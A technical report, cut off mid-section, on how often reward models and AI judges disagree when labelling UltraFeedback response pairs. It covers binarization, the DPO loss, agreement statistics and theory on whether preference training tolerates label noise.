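# How often reward models and AI judges disagree on the same response pairs, and what the disagreement does to preference training

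## How reward models and judges label response pairs

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which a language model learns which of two responses people prefer. A developer collects prompts, obtains two responses to each, and has a person or a program decide which is better. The developer labels the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training shifts the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

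Companies with large budgets paid people to label response pairs. Most open projects could not afford that at scale, so they used AI systems instead. Some use a judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare responses. Others use a reward model, a model trained only to rate responses. In this report, "labeler" means either one.

On UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many open chat models, two labelers often pick different winners for about a quarter of the response pairs. Researchers disagree about how this affects training. The errors may average out over tens of thousands of pairs, or training may amplify them. The labelers may also be applying different standards, in which case their disagreements are not errors. The answer depends on what each labeler outputs, what it learned from, and how much of its output is kept in the label.

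### UltraFeedback and its binarized version

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scoring prompt defined each score, showed all four responses together, and required a reason for every score.

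In a separate pass, GPT-4 read each response alone, wrote a critique and gave one overall score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on these overall scores and an otherwise matching one on the average of the four quality scores, then compared both models' choices with human ones. The change in scoring method shifted agreement with people by no more than a percentage point on three of four test datasets. On WebGPT, the fourth dataset, the model trained on overall scores matched people on 62.0% of pairs, against 65.2% for the other. One explanation the researchers offer is that GPT-4 applies a less consistent standard when it sees responses one at a time.

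The usual way to turn four scored responses into a pair, called binarization, comes from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an open chat model of that name. The researchers took the response with the highest mean score as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. They picked at random rather than taking the lowest-scoring response because this made the data more diverse and the training task harder. The resulting dataset has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, and researchers still train on it, as in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

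If the four mean scores are 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2, the response with 4.5 wins, and one time in three the rule pairs it with the 4.25 response. The label then depends on a single point on one of the four qualities. Such a pair is a near-tie, and either label would be defensible, but binarization erases the difference between it and a lopsided pair. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) criticize this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, using the example of two pairs, one scored 1 against 5 and the other 2 against 3, that end up with identical labels. They also point out that some binarized versions rank responses by the overall score and others by the average of the four qualities, so "the UltraFeedback label" can mean two things even with a single labeler.

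### Four labelers

GPT-4, as a judge, outputs text that contains scores. Its scoring standard depends partly on the criteria in the prompt, which a project can rewrite. The other three labelers' standards are encoded in their weights.

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) designed PairRM, the ranker in *LLM-Blender*, to compare responses directly. They argued that good responses often differ only slightly, and that even people struggle to grade one without seeing the alternative. PairRM therefore reads the prompt and both responses as one sequence and gives each response a score that holds only for that pairing. The difference between the two scores is its confidence in the winner. Because swapping the responses can change the result, they shuffled the order during training to make the ranker more consistent.

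That first ranker learned from automatic measures of how closely a response resembled a reference answer. Its successor, PairRM, learned from six preference datasets. The model card, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, lists UltraFeedback among them and describes all six as human-preference data, although UltraFeedback's scores came from GPT-4. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters and accepts at most 412 tokens, or word fragments, of each response. UltraFeedback responses average about 305 tokens, so PairRM presumably judges some pairs of long responses on only part of the text.

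ArmoRM, the reward model of Wang and colleagues, rates each response separately on 19 attributes and then combines the ratings. They started from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and fitted a layer on top that predicts the 19 ratings, among them helpfulness, correctness, code readability and safety. A small network called the gate reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The idea is that a dangerous request should put weight on safety and a math problem should not. The final score is

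R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · [rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ · v(x, y)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, rᵢ the i-th rating, gᵢ its weight, and v the rating for verbosity. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ to bring that correlation to zero.

ArmoRM uses UltraFeedback at every stage. Five of its 19 attributes are GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores, four for individual qualities and one overall. The dataset is also the largest single source of ratings (240,000 examples) and of pairs for the gate (340,000), and it is the reference data for the verbosity correction. Part of ArmoRM's agreement with UltraFeedback's labels may therefore come from training on GPT-4's scores, and the same applies to PairRM.

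Skywork-Reward has the simplest output, one score per response. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 8 and 27 billion parameters on only 80,000 pairs selected from open preference datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a second generation of models, with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million curated pairs. *Helpful or Safe?*, a comparison of labelers on UltraFeedback, describes the 8-billion-parameter V2 model as trained without that dataset, which makes it a more independent check on GPT-4's labels than PairRM or ArmoRM.

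The raw scores of these models are on unrelated scales. On pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found average score gaps between the two responses of 4.5 to 9.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model, depending on the category, and of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, so a gap that is large for ArmoRM would be negligible for Skywork-Reward. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, note that these two were the most-downloaded dedicated reward models in their pool in July 2026. They compare models only on measures that don't change when scores are rescaled, which for a response pair means recording which response wins but not by how much.

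### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the form that Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, give it, the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, r(x, y) is a hidden number for the quality of response y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal r, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

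Under this model, labelers with identical tastes can still disagree. If two of them each draw a winner at random with these probabilities, they will differ on 39% of pairs with a gap of 1 and on 9% of pairs with a gap of 3. Wang and colleagues mention a known limit of the model. Giving each response one score always produces a consistent ranking, so the model cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. PairRM does not have this limit because the score it gives a response depends on the other response in the pair.

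Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, uses the same formula to train the chatbot itself, with no separate reward model in the loop. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, set out the derivation. It starts from a common goal: give responses that earn a high reward, but pay a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a frozen reference model. For the model π\* that best meets this goal,

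r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

where π\*(y | x) is the probability that this model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and Z(x) is a normalizing term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π\* gives the DPO loss:

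L = −E[ log σ(m) ]

m = β log[ π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

In these two lines, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, θ is the set of weights that training adjusts, and E is the average over the dataset. The implicit margin m measures how much more strongly the model in training favors the chosen response than the reference model does.

Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the margin m is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the label were reversed, the margin would be −1 and the loss 1.31. The labeler affects the loss only by deciding which response counts as chosen, so the formula is the same whether GPT-4 scored the pair 5 to 1 or 3 to 2. The argument over amplification starts from the fact that how hard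 the loss pushes on a pair depends on m.

### Agreement rate, flip rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate of two labelers is the share of pairs on which they pick the same winner. The flip rate is the share of labels that are reversed, either because a second labeler picked the other response or as a deliberate change in an experiment. If the second labeler never declares a tie, the flip rate is one minus the agreement rate. In *Helpful or Safe?*, ArmoRM rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs and agreed with the stored label on 74.6% of them, a flip rate of 25.4%.

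A coin would have agreed on half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e the rate to expect by chance. For ArmoRM, κ = (0.746 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.49. ArmoRM and the stored labels thus reach about half of the agreement that was available beyond chance.

The standard way to calculate kappa estimates chance agreement, p_e, from how often each labeler picks the first response and how often the second. Datasets usually store the chosen response first, so the original labeler appears to pick "first" every time. p_e then comes out at 0.746, equal to the observed agreement, and kappa is exactly zero. Shuffling the order within each pair restores a chance level of about 50%, and allowing ties lowers it. When Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human annotators on 400 pairs, they allowed a tie as a third verdict and took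 chance agreement to be 33%. Their 59.7% agreement rate then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40, whereas the same rate without ties would give 0.19.

A flip rate measures how often two labelers disagree, not how often either is wrong. Suppose every pair has one correct winner and the two labelers err independently, each with probability e. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), so a flip rate of 25.4% would mean that each is wrong on about 15% of pairs. If the labelers share mistakes, as they may when one has learned from the other's scores, the error rate is higher. The calculation does not apply to pairs that have no correct winner.

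### Two meanings of relabeling

Relabeling UltraFeedback with a reward model can mean two different things. One method keeps each pair and uses the reward model to pick the winner again, so the only possible change is a reversal. Sun and colleagues did this with PairRM so that their old and new data would reflect the same preferences. The other method rescores all the available responses and keeps the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones as the pair.

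The four responses from before had GPT-4 means of 4.5 (A), 4.25 (B), 3 (C) and 2 (D). Suppose binarization chose A and rejected B, and a new labeler ranks the four B, A, D, C from best to worst. Relabeling the original pair reverses it, so B is chosen and A is rejected. Making a new pair from the labeler's best and worst responses means B is chosen, C is rejected, and A is dropped from the dataset. A flip rate makes sense only in the first case, where the pair stays fixed.

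If a model trained on the best-and-worst data turns out better, the cause may be the new labeler or the wider gap in quality between the responses. Melikidze and colleagues treat the choice of pair as a separate variable and test the best-and-worst rule and UltraFeedback's rule as different methods. Pairs can also change without a new labeler, because binarization includes a random draw. Repeating the draw on the same GPT-4 scores would replace the rejected response for about two prompts in three.

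### Why open projects turned to open reward models

UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores for a fixed set of responses by 17 models, most of them from 2023, so a newer model trained on it learns from other models' writing. The alternative is to use on-policy pairs, which are made from the responses of the model being trained. Each round of training involves sampling several responses from the model, labeling them, and training on the resulting pairs. GPT-4's stored scores don't cover these new responses, so every round needs a labeler that can process a large batch of new text.

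An open reward model can label response pairs on a project's own hardware, at a fraction of the price of a large commercial judge. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and Wang and colleagues proposed it as a cheaper substitute in many labeling jobs. These scores measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, so they don't show whether ArmoRM and GPT-4 would pick the same winners on UltraFeedback.

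Wang and colleagues also cite several studies in which repeated rounds of fresh sampling beat DPO on a fixed dataset by wide margins, but the advantage doesn't hold for every model. Sun and colleagues used PairRM to label both fresh samples and UltraFeedback's responses, and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. One round of training on fresh samples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for UltraFeedback's responses. Zephyr's starting model gained 5.6 points from fresh samples and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's responses, and the small model Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own samples. The researchers conclude that a model gains from varied outside responses early on and from its own responses later.

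Judges and fixed datasets are still in use. Melikidze and colleagues use a large language model to pick the winning response in each pair in their new datasets. They also describe a method, used to train the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, that needs no labeler. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and takes the large model's response as the winner.

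## Measured disagreement on UltraFeedback-style pairs

Most published figures compare a reward model with UltraFeedback's stored labels. Very few compare two reward models on the same pairs, which is the figure anyone replacing ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward would need. The figures also come from different samples, and some count ties or are based on judgments of new responses.

### Reward models against the stored labels

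*Helpful or Safe?* (ICML 2026), the source of the 74.6% figure for ArmoRM, also tested the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same 500 random pairs. Skywork matched the stored label on 365 pairs (73.0%), eight fewer than ArmoRM's 373.

Skywork's rate of 73% was measured on a sample of 500 pairs, so its rate on the whole dataset could plausibly lie anywhere from 69% to 77%. That range is a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate. The standard error of a rate p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.0 points here.

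The third scorer was ArmoRM's safety rating alone, one of the 19 ratings that the model's gate normally combines. It was trained on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and not on UltraFeedback. It matched the labels on 45.2% of pairs, slightly below chance, plausibly because the labels favor helpfulness where helpfulness and safety conflict. The p-value is 0.033, so a scorer unrelated to the labels would land at least this far from 50% in about one sample in thirty. This is modest evidence that the safety rating tends to disagree with the labels, and much stronger evidence that it doesn't tend to agree with them.

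The largest sample comes from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), whose paper *PLC-DPO* proposes a way to correct labels during training. As an outside check on the method, they scored 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with an independent reward model, which disagreed with the stored label on 22.9% of them (95% interval about ±0.9 points). They cite the *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper for the reward model but do not give the model's size. It was probably the version built on Llama-3.1-8B, which they use as a judge elsewhere.

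The two match rates for this family of reward models, 73.0% and 77.1%, differ by about two standard errors, which chance could just about explain. A difference in models could also explain it, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* covers 8-billion-parameter models built on both Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and the model name given in *Helpful or Safe?* could refer to either. The two samples may also come from different binarized versions of the dataset.

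Training on the labels does not guarantee a higher match rate. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO, then used the model's implicit margin to predict the winners of unseen test pairs. The predictions matched the labels on 71.2% of pairs. One of their proposed variants reached 80.0%, with most of the gain on pairs whose GPT-4 scores were close. The labels therefore contain some regularity that outside reward models do not capture, even among near-ties.

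### Judges against other labelers

Chittepu and colleagues judged their trained models' responses with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model that Cui and colleagues had trained on UltraFeedback and three other preference datasets. As a check, they compared UltraRM with GPT-4.1-mini on 512 prompts and found 69.0% agreement, plus or minus 2.2 points. That margin is close to one standard error for a sample of this size, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The two models disagreed on about three in ten comparisons even though UltraRM was trained largely on scores from GPT-4, an earlier GPT model.

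In the same experiments, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two response pairs at a time and asked which pair had the clearer winner. Its answer matched UltraFeedback's score gaps 75.4% of the time, excluding the 7.9% of cases it called ties. This figure is not the rate at which GPT-4.1 agreed with the stored labels about which response in a pair was better.

Two judges from the same company also disagree. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, released about a year apart, to compare a trained model's responses with those of the model it started from. Cohen's kappa between the judges was 0.61 on UltraFeedback's test prompts (90% interval 0.59 to 0.64) and 0.56 on a second dataset. Because the judges could declare ties, the raw agreement for a kappa of 0.61 would be about 81% if ties were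 rare and about 74% if they were common enough to bring chance agreement down to a third.

The overall win rates did not show this disagreement because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. The trained model's win rate was 62.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 62.2% with GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who checks a new judge only by its average win rate would conclude that it was interchangeable with the old one.

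*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) compared judges from different companies. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each prompt, and the paper measured other judges' agreement with those rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of response pairs that two judges order the same way minus the share they order differently. Without ties, the agreement rate is (1 + τ)/2, so Gemini 3 Pro agreed with GPT-4.1 on 74% of pairs (τ = 0.48) and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with it on about 75% (τ = 0.51).

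The prompts for these pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human-labeled conversations, rather than from UltraFeedback. The responses came from a model that the researchers had trained to produce a mixture of good answers containing the word "AI" and bad answers without it. When GPT-4.1 had ranked a good answer containing "AI" best and a bad answer without it worst, Gemini 3 Pro agreed in 99.8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 99.4%. Those were the most lopsided pairs, and the same judges differ on a quarter of all pairs. The agreement rate therefore depends as much on the pairs as on the two labelers, and a dataset built from best and worst responses should show far fewer flips than one whose rejected responses are drawn at random.

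The remaining comparisons involve human judgments. UltraFeedback's own human check found a 59.7% match with ties counted, but it is mostly of historical interest now. In *RLTHF* (2025), relabeling by a model reversed 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Flip rates of about a quarter therefore also occur outside UltraFeedback and in human labels.

| Labelers compared | Pairs | Sample | Agreement | Source | Date |
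|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, default score, and stored labels | UltraFeedback | 500 pairs | 74.6% | *Helpful or Safe?* | 2026 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) and stored labels | UltraFeedback | 500 pairs | 73.0% | *Helpful or Safe?* | 2026 |
| ArmoRM, safety rating only, and stored labels | UltraFeedback | 500 pairs | 45.2% | *Helpful or Safe?* | 2026 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (size not given) and stored labels | UltraFeedback, held out | 8,000 pairs | 77.1% | Cho and colleagues | 2026 |
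| UltraRM and GPT-4.1-mini | Model responses | 512 prompts | 69.0% | Chittepu and colleagues | 2025 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | New responses to UltraFeedback test prompts | About 2,000 prompts | Kappa 0.61, ties allowed | Jindal and colleagues | 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro | Four responses each to HH-RLHF prompts | Not given | Tau 0.48, about 74% | Hahm and colleagues | 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four responses each to HH-RLHF prompts | Not given | Tau 0.51, about 75% | Hahm and colleagues | 2026 |
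| GPT-4 and single human annotators | UltraFeedback | 400 pairs | 59.7%, ties counted | Cui and colleagues | 2024 |

### Labels that change without a new labeler

Some of this disagreement would exist even if every project used the same labeler, because GPT-4's overall scores and its separate quality scores do not always rank the same response first. Argilla, a maker of data-annotation software, sorted the chosen responses by rating and found that some had the highest possible overall score, 10, but a highly negative critique from GPT-4. Argilla traced the fault to about 2,000 examples, reported it to UltraFeedback's developers, and built its own binarized version of the dataset from the separate quality ratings instead of the overall scores.

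A response with a mistaken 10 will almost always win its pair. If each of the 2,000 examples belongs to a different prompt, the error affects about 3% of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts. Argilla doesn't report how many labels changed when it switched scores, but the number is probably larger, since the two kinds of score can also differ when there is no mistaken 10. Argilla saw the same mismatch in the pairs used to train Zephyr. This suggests that the winners in those pairs were chosen by overall score, although the Zephyr paper describes choosing them by mean score.

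An AI judge's verdicts also depend on its prompt. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested labelers on pairs in which one answer was verifiably correct and the other was not. GPT-4o-mini picked the correct answer on 81% of math pairs with the judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark and on 64% with the one from AlpacaEval. Switching from the first prompt to the second must have changed at least 17% of its verdicts, and more if some changed from wrong to right.

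The same reasoning applies to ArmoRM's individual ratings, which some researchers use as separate labelers. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), for example, uses one rating for helpfulness and another for honesty. In *Helpful or Safe?*, ArmoRM's default score matched 74.6% of labels and its safety rating matched 45.2%, so the two must have picked different winners on at least 29.4% of the pairs, which is more than the flip rate between ArmoRM and GPT-4.

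Software settings can change which of two responses a reward model prefers. Reward models usually process several responses at once, and the number processed together, the batch size, should not affect the scores. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that changing only the batch size from 1 to 5 moved one model's agreement with the labels on 985 UltraFeedback test pairs from 43.1% to 47.7%, a net change of 45 pairs. Agreement near 50% is unsurprising for this model because it estimates how harmful a response is.

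Interconnects found several causes. Some software cut off the end-of-text marker, where many reward models compute their score. Small rounding errors also vary with how the texts are batched. One older type of model handled batches so badly that five copies of the same text received scores from −1.98 to −2.74. If two responses' scores differ by less than that spread, the winner depends on their position in the batch.

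Better models are less affected by batch size, though after two fixes a stronger reward model still moved from 76.4% to 77.6% on the same 985 pairs as the batch size went from 1 to 20. Its average gap between chosen and rejected responses was 2.6, compared with roughly zero for the harm model, and Interconnects suggests that wide gaps may make a label less sensitive to such noise. It puts the likely error at 1 to 3% for most results of this kind. The 1.6-point difference between ArmoRM and Skywork in *Helpful or Safe?* falls within that range, before counting sampling error.

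### What two match rates say about a third

Skywork matches the stored label on 73.0% of pairs and ArmoRM on 74.6%, so they disagree with it on 27.0% and 25.4% respectively. These figures don't show how often the two models agree with each other. Each pair has only two responses, so when both models disagree with the label, they pick the same winner. Their agreement with each other therefore depends on how often they disagree with the label on the same pairs.

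If the two sets of departures don't overlap, the models differ on 27.0 + 25.4 = 52.4% of pairs and agree on 47.6%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. If Skywork departs on every pair where ArmoRM does, they differ on just 1.6% and agree on 98.4%. In general, two labelers that match a third at rates a and b agree with each other at a rate between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|.

Suppose instead that the departures are independent, so that knowing where one model departs says nothing about where the other does. The models then agree on

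0.730 × 0.746 + 0.270 × 0.254 ≈ 0.61

or 61% of pairs. Independence is a natural first guess but probably a poor one, because some pairs are harder than others. Imagine that half the pairs have an obvious winner, which every labeler picks, and that the other half are near-ties, on which each labeler in effect tosses its own coin. Any two labelers then agree on 75% of all pairs, whether or not GPT-4 is one of them. The same match rates thus fit a flip rate between the two reward models of 39% or of 25%, and if the models share a standard that GPT-4 lacks, the rate could be much lower still.

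A second model treats difficulty as a matter of degree. For each pair, take the difference between the scores that a labeler gives to the two responses, with the responses in random order. Assume that two labelers' differences follow a joint normal distribution, centered on zero, with correlation r. Then

agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The reason is geometric. Each labeler's score difference corresponds to a direction in a plane, and the angle between the two directions is arccos(r). A response pair is a random point in that plane, and each labeler picks a winner by which side of a line the point falls on, the line being at right angles to its own direction. The labelers disagree when the point falls between the two lines, which happens with probability arccos(r)/π.

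With r = 0.7, the agreement rate is about 75%. A correlation of 0.7 would usually count as a strong relationship between two measures of quality, yet two labelers with that correlation still disagree on a quarter of pairs. To agree on 90% of pairs, they would need a correlation of 0.95. By the same formula, the 69.0% agreement between UltraRM and GPT-4.1-mini corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, and Cho and colleagues' 77.1% corresponds to 0.75.

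The formula also gives an error rate if we assume that each response has a true quality. If each labeler's score is that quality plus its own random error, with errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.7 between the labelers implies a correlation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 between each labeler and the truth. By the same formula, each labeler matches the truth on about 82% of pairs and is wrong on about 18%. The simpler calculation, which treats every pair as equally hard, gave 15%. The normal model gives a higher number because both labelers tend to fail on the same close pairs, where their shared errors count as agreement.

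Data from Chittepu and colleagues allow a rough test of the normal assumption. Their ordinary DPO model matched 71.2% of labels, which corresponds to r = 0.62 under that assumption. With the chosen response always placed first, the assumption then predicts a correlation of about 0.43 between the model's implicit margin and GPT-4's score gap, but they measured 0.29. GPT-4's score gap was thus a weaker guide to the model's margin than predicted, and disagreement may be more common among seemingly clear pairs than the assumption implies. The formula is therefore suitable only for order-of-magnitude estimates.

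### The comparison that is missing

A search in December 2026 found no study that reports how often GPT-4, ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward and PairRM agree on the same UltraFeedback pairs. It also found no agreement rate for PairRM on UltraFeedback, although relabeling the dataset with PairRM, as Sun and colleagues did, also produces the share of pairs whose preferred response changes.

Two studies come close to measuring this disagreement. Frick and colleagues ran ArmoRM, the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model, and GPT-4o-mini on the same pairs of correct and incorrect answers. ArmoRM and Skywork both picked the correct answer 61% of the time, averaged over five subjects. Two labelers with that accuracy can agree on anywhere from 22% to 100% of pairs under the bounds above, so equal accuracy is almost no evidence of whether they make the same choices.

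*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models, including ArmoRM and five versions of Skywork-Reward, on responses to 1,000 prompts. For each pair of reward models, the study selected the ten response pairs on which the models' rescaled score gaps differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided the winner. It agreed with the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward on 91.6% of that model's disputed pairs, with ArmoRM on 48.3%, and with the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B on 24.9%.

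The method deliberately selects the worst conflicts, so it cannot give an ordinary agreement rate, and the last figure does not mean that this model is usually wrong. The ten rates average almost exactly 50%, as they would if two models disagreed on nearly every selected pair and one had to lose. The rescaling may also affect the result, because it divides each model's scores by their full range. A single extreme score therefore shrinks all of that model's other gaps and changes which pairs count as most disputed. Still, the model that came last here had scored 96.4 on RewardBench, against 93.8 for the one that came first, which is a reason for caution about picking a labeler by its benchmark score.

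The missing measurement would not be hard to make with the 2,000 test pairs of the binarized UltraFeedback. A researcher could put the two responses of each pair in random order and record which one each of the four labelers picks. With 2,000 pairs, the 95% interval around a rate of 75% extends about 2 percentage points either way, half as wide as with 500. The researcher should run GPT-4 and PairRM on every pair in both orders, since order can change their verdicts. The researcher should also mark the pairs in which PairRM's 412-token limit cuts a response short, state the exact version of each model, and fix the software settings in advance.

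Counting the pairs on which the four labelers split four to none, three to one, or two to two would be more informative than their six pairwise agreement rates. If the even splits fall mainly where GPT-4's scores were close, near-ties explain most of the disagreement. If one labeler often disagrees with the other three on pairs where GPT-4's scores were far apart, that labeler is either faulty or applying a different standard. The researcher should also run GPT-4 twice on the same pairs with the same prompt to measure how often it reverses its own verdicts. Without that measurement, nobody can say how much of a 25% flip rate is due to the second labeler.

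## The case that preference optimization tolerates the disagreement

UltraFeedback has about 61,100 training pairs, so one wrong label has little influence on the finished model. If the wrong labels don't share a bias, their effects should mostly cancel out. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) and *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) develop the theory behind this view. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) supports it with an experiment that improved a chat model using pairs no labeler had judged.

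The defensible claim is that at flip rates like those on UltraFeedback, training still moves the model in the right direction, and more data can make up for the noise. None of these researchers thinks that wrong labels are harmless at every flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues found DPO robust in some settings, but its performance dropped significantly at high flip rates.

### How random flips weaken a preference

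Suppose that the better of two responses would win with probability p under an ideal labeler, and that a random process then reverses a share e of all labels. The better response can end up as "chosen" in two ways. Either it wins and the label stands, which has probability (1 − e)p, or it loses and the label flips, which has probability e(1 − p). The observed probability q is the sum:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

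Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Random flips at rate e therefore shrink every preference's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below 0.5, so the better response still wins more often than it loses. With e = 0.25, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.70, 0.6 becomes 0.55, and 0.5 stays the same.

Averaged over many such labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit margin m satisfies σ(m) = q. For p = 0.9, the best margin is 2.20 with clean labels and 0.85 with a quarter of them flipped. Even the smaller margin is large in practice, because with β = 0.1 it means that training has multiplied the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 4,800, relative to the reference model. Real training usually stops well short of that minimum, but it moves the margin in the same direction.

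Random flips increase the amount of data needed. Recovering the true preference rate p from the observed rate q and the flip rate e uses the formula p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which divides the sampling error in q by 1 − 2e. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the same precision takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. At e = 0.25 that is four times as many, and UltraFeedback's 61,100 pairs would be equivalent to about 15,000 clean ones. The multiple is higher for lopsided pairs, about nine for p = 0.9, because the flips turn a 90–10 split into a 70–30 split, which has more sampling variance.

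Chowdhury and colleagues prove a matching result for a simplified language model with d adjustable parameters. After training on n pairs, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

(1/(1 − 2e)) · √(d/n)

Keeping this bound fixed as e rises from 0 to 0.25 again takes four times as much data. However, the proof covers a modified DPO loss that corrects for a known flip rate, not ordinary DPO.

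A flip rate of 25% between two labelers also overstates the problem if the goal is to match the truth. Under the independence assumption used earlier, each labeler is wrong on about 15% of pairs. Training then needs about twice as many pairs as it would with clean labels, so UltraFeedback would be equivalent to 30,000 clean pairs.

### What Im and Li prove

The shrinkage formula describes repeated labels of one pair, but UltraFeedback has one label per pair, so a model can average out the errors only by learning patterns that many pairs share. Im and Li analyze when this happens for DPO and several of its variants.

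They represent each prompt by its embedding, the model's final internal vector, and assume that the embeddings form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere. The preferred response is a single token that differs between the clusters. Each label flips independently with probability e. Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

With N training examples in d dimensions, and clusters whose tightness is γ, the trained model misranks at most a share

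c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

of new examples, where c is a constant. This holds with high probability as long as e stays below one half by a margin proportional to ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N). The flip rate does not appear in the error bound. Below the threshold, random flips leave the guarantee untouched, and the threshold moves toward one half as the dataset grows. For loose clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same square as before.

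The proof uses the same shrinkage. Random flips shorten the vector between the average "positive" and average "negative" embedding by a factor of 1 − 2e but barely change its direction. Early training moves the model's decision boundary according to that direction, so shortening the vector does little damage.

As stated, the theorem does not apply to any real preference dataset. It requires cos φ < 1/5, where φ is half the angle between the clusters, and tan φ ≤ √(log N). Together these conditions require log N to be above 24, so N must exceed 26 billion. The theorem is still useful for showing how the data requirement scales, and Im and Li support that part with experiments. When they flipped labels for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy withstood higher flip rates on the dataset whose two clusters were further apart. The responses in those experiments were at most six tokens long, so the task was closer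 to sorting statements into two types than to choosing between two essays.

### Why near-ties may matter little

Labelers disagree more often on some pairs than on others. If they disagree mainly on pairs where the two responses are almost equally good, a wrong label does little harm, because the response it favors is nearly as good as the other.

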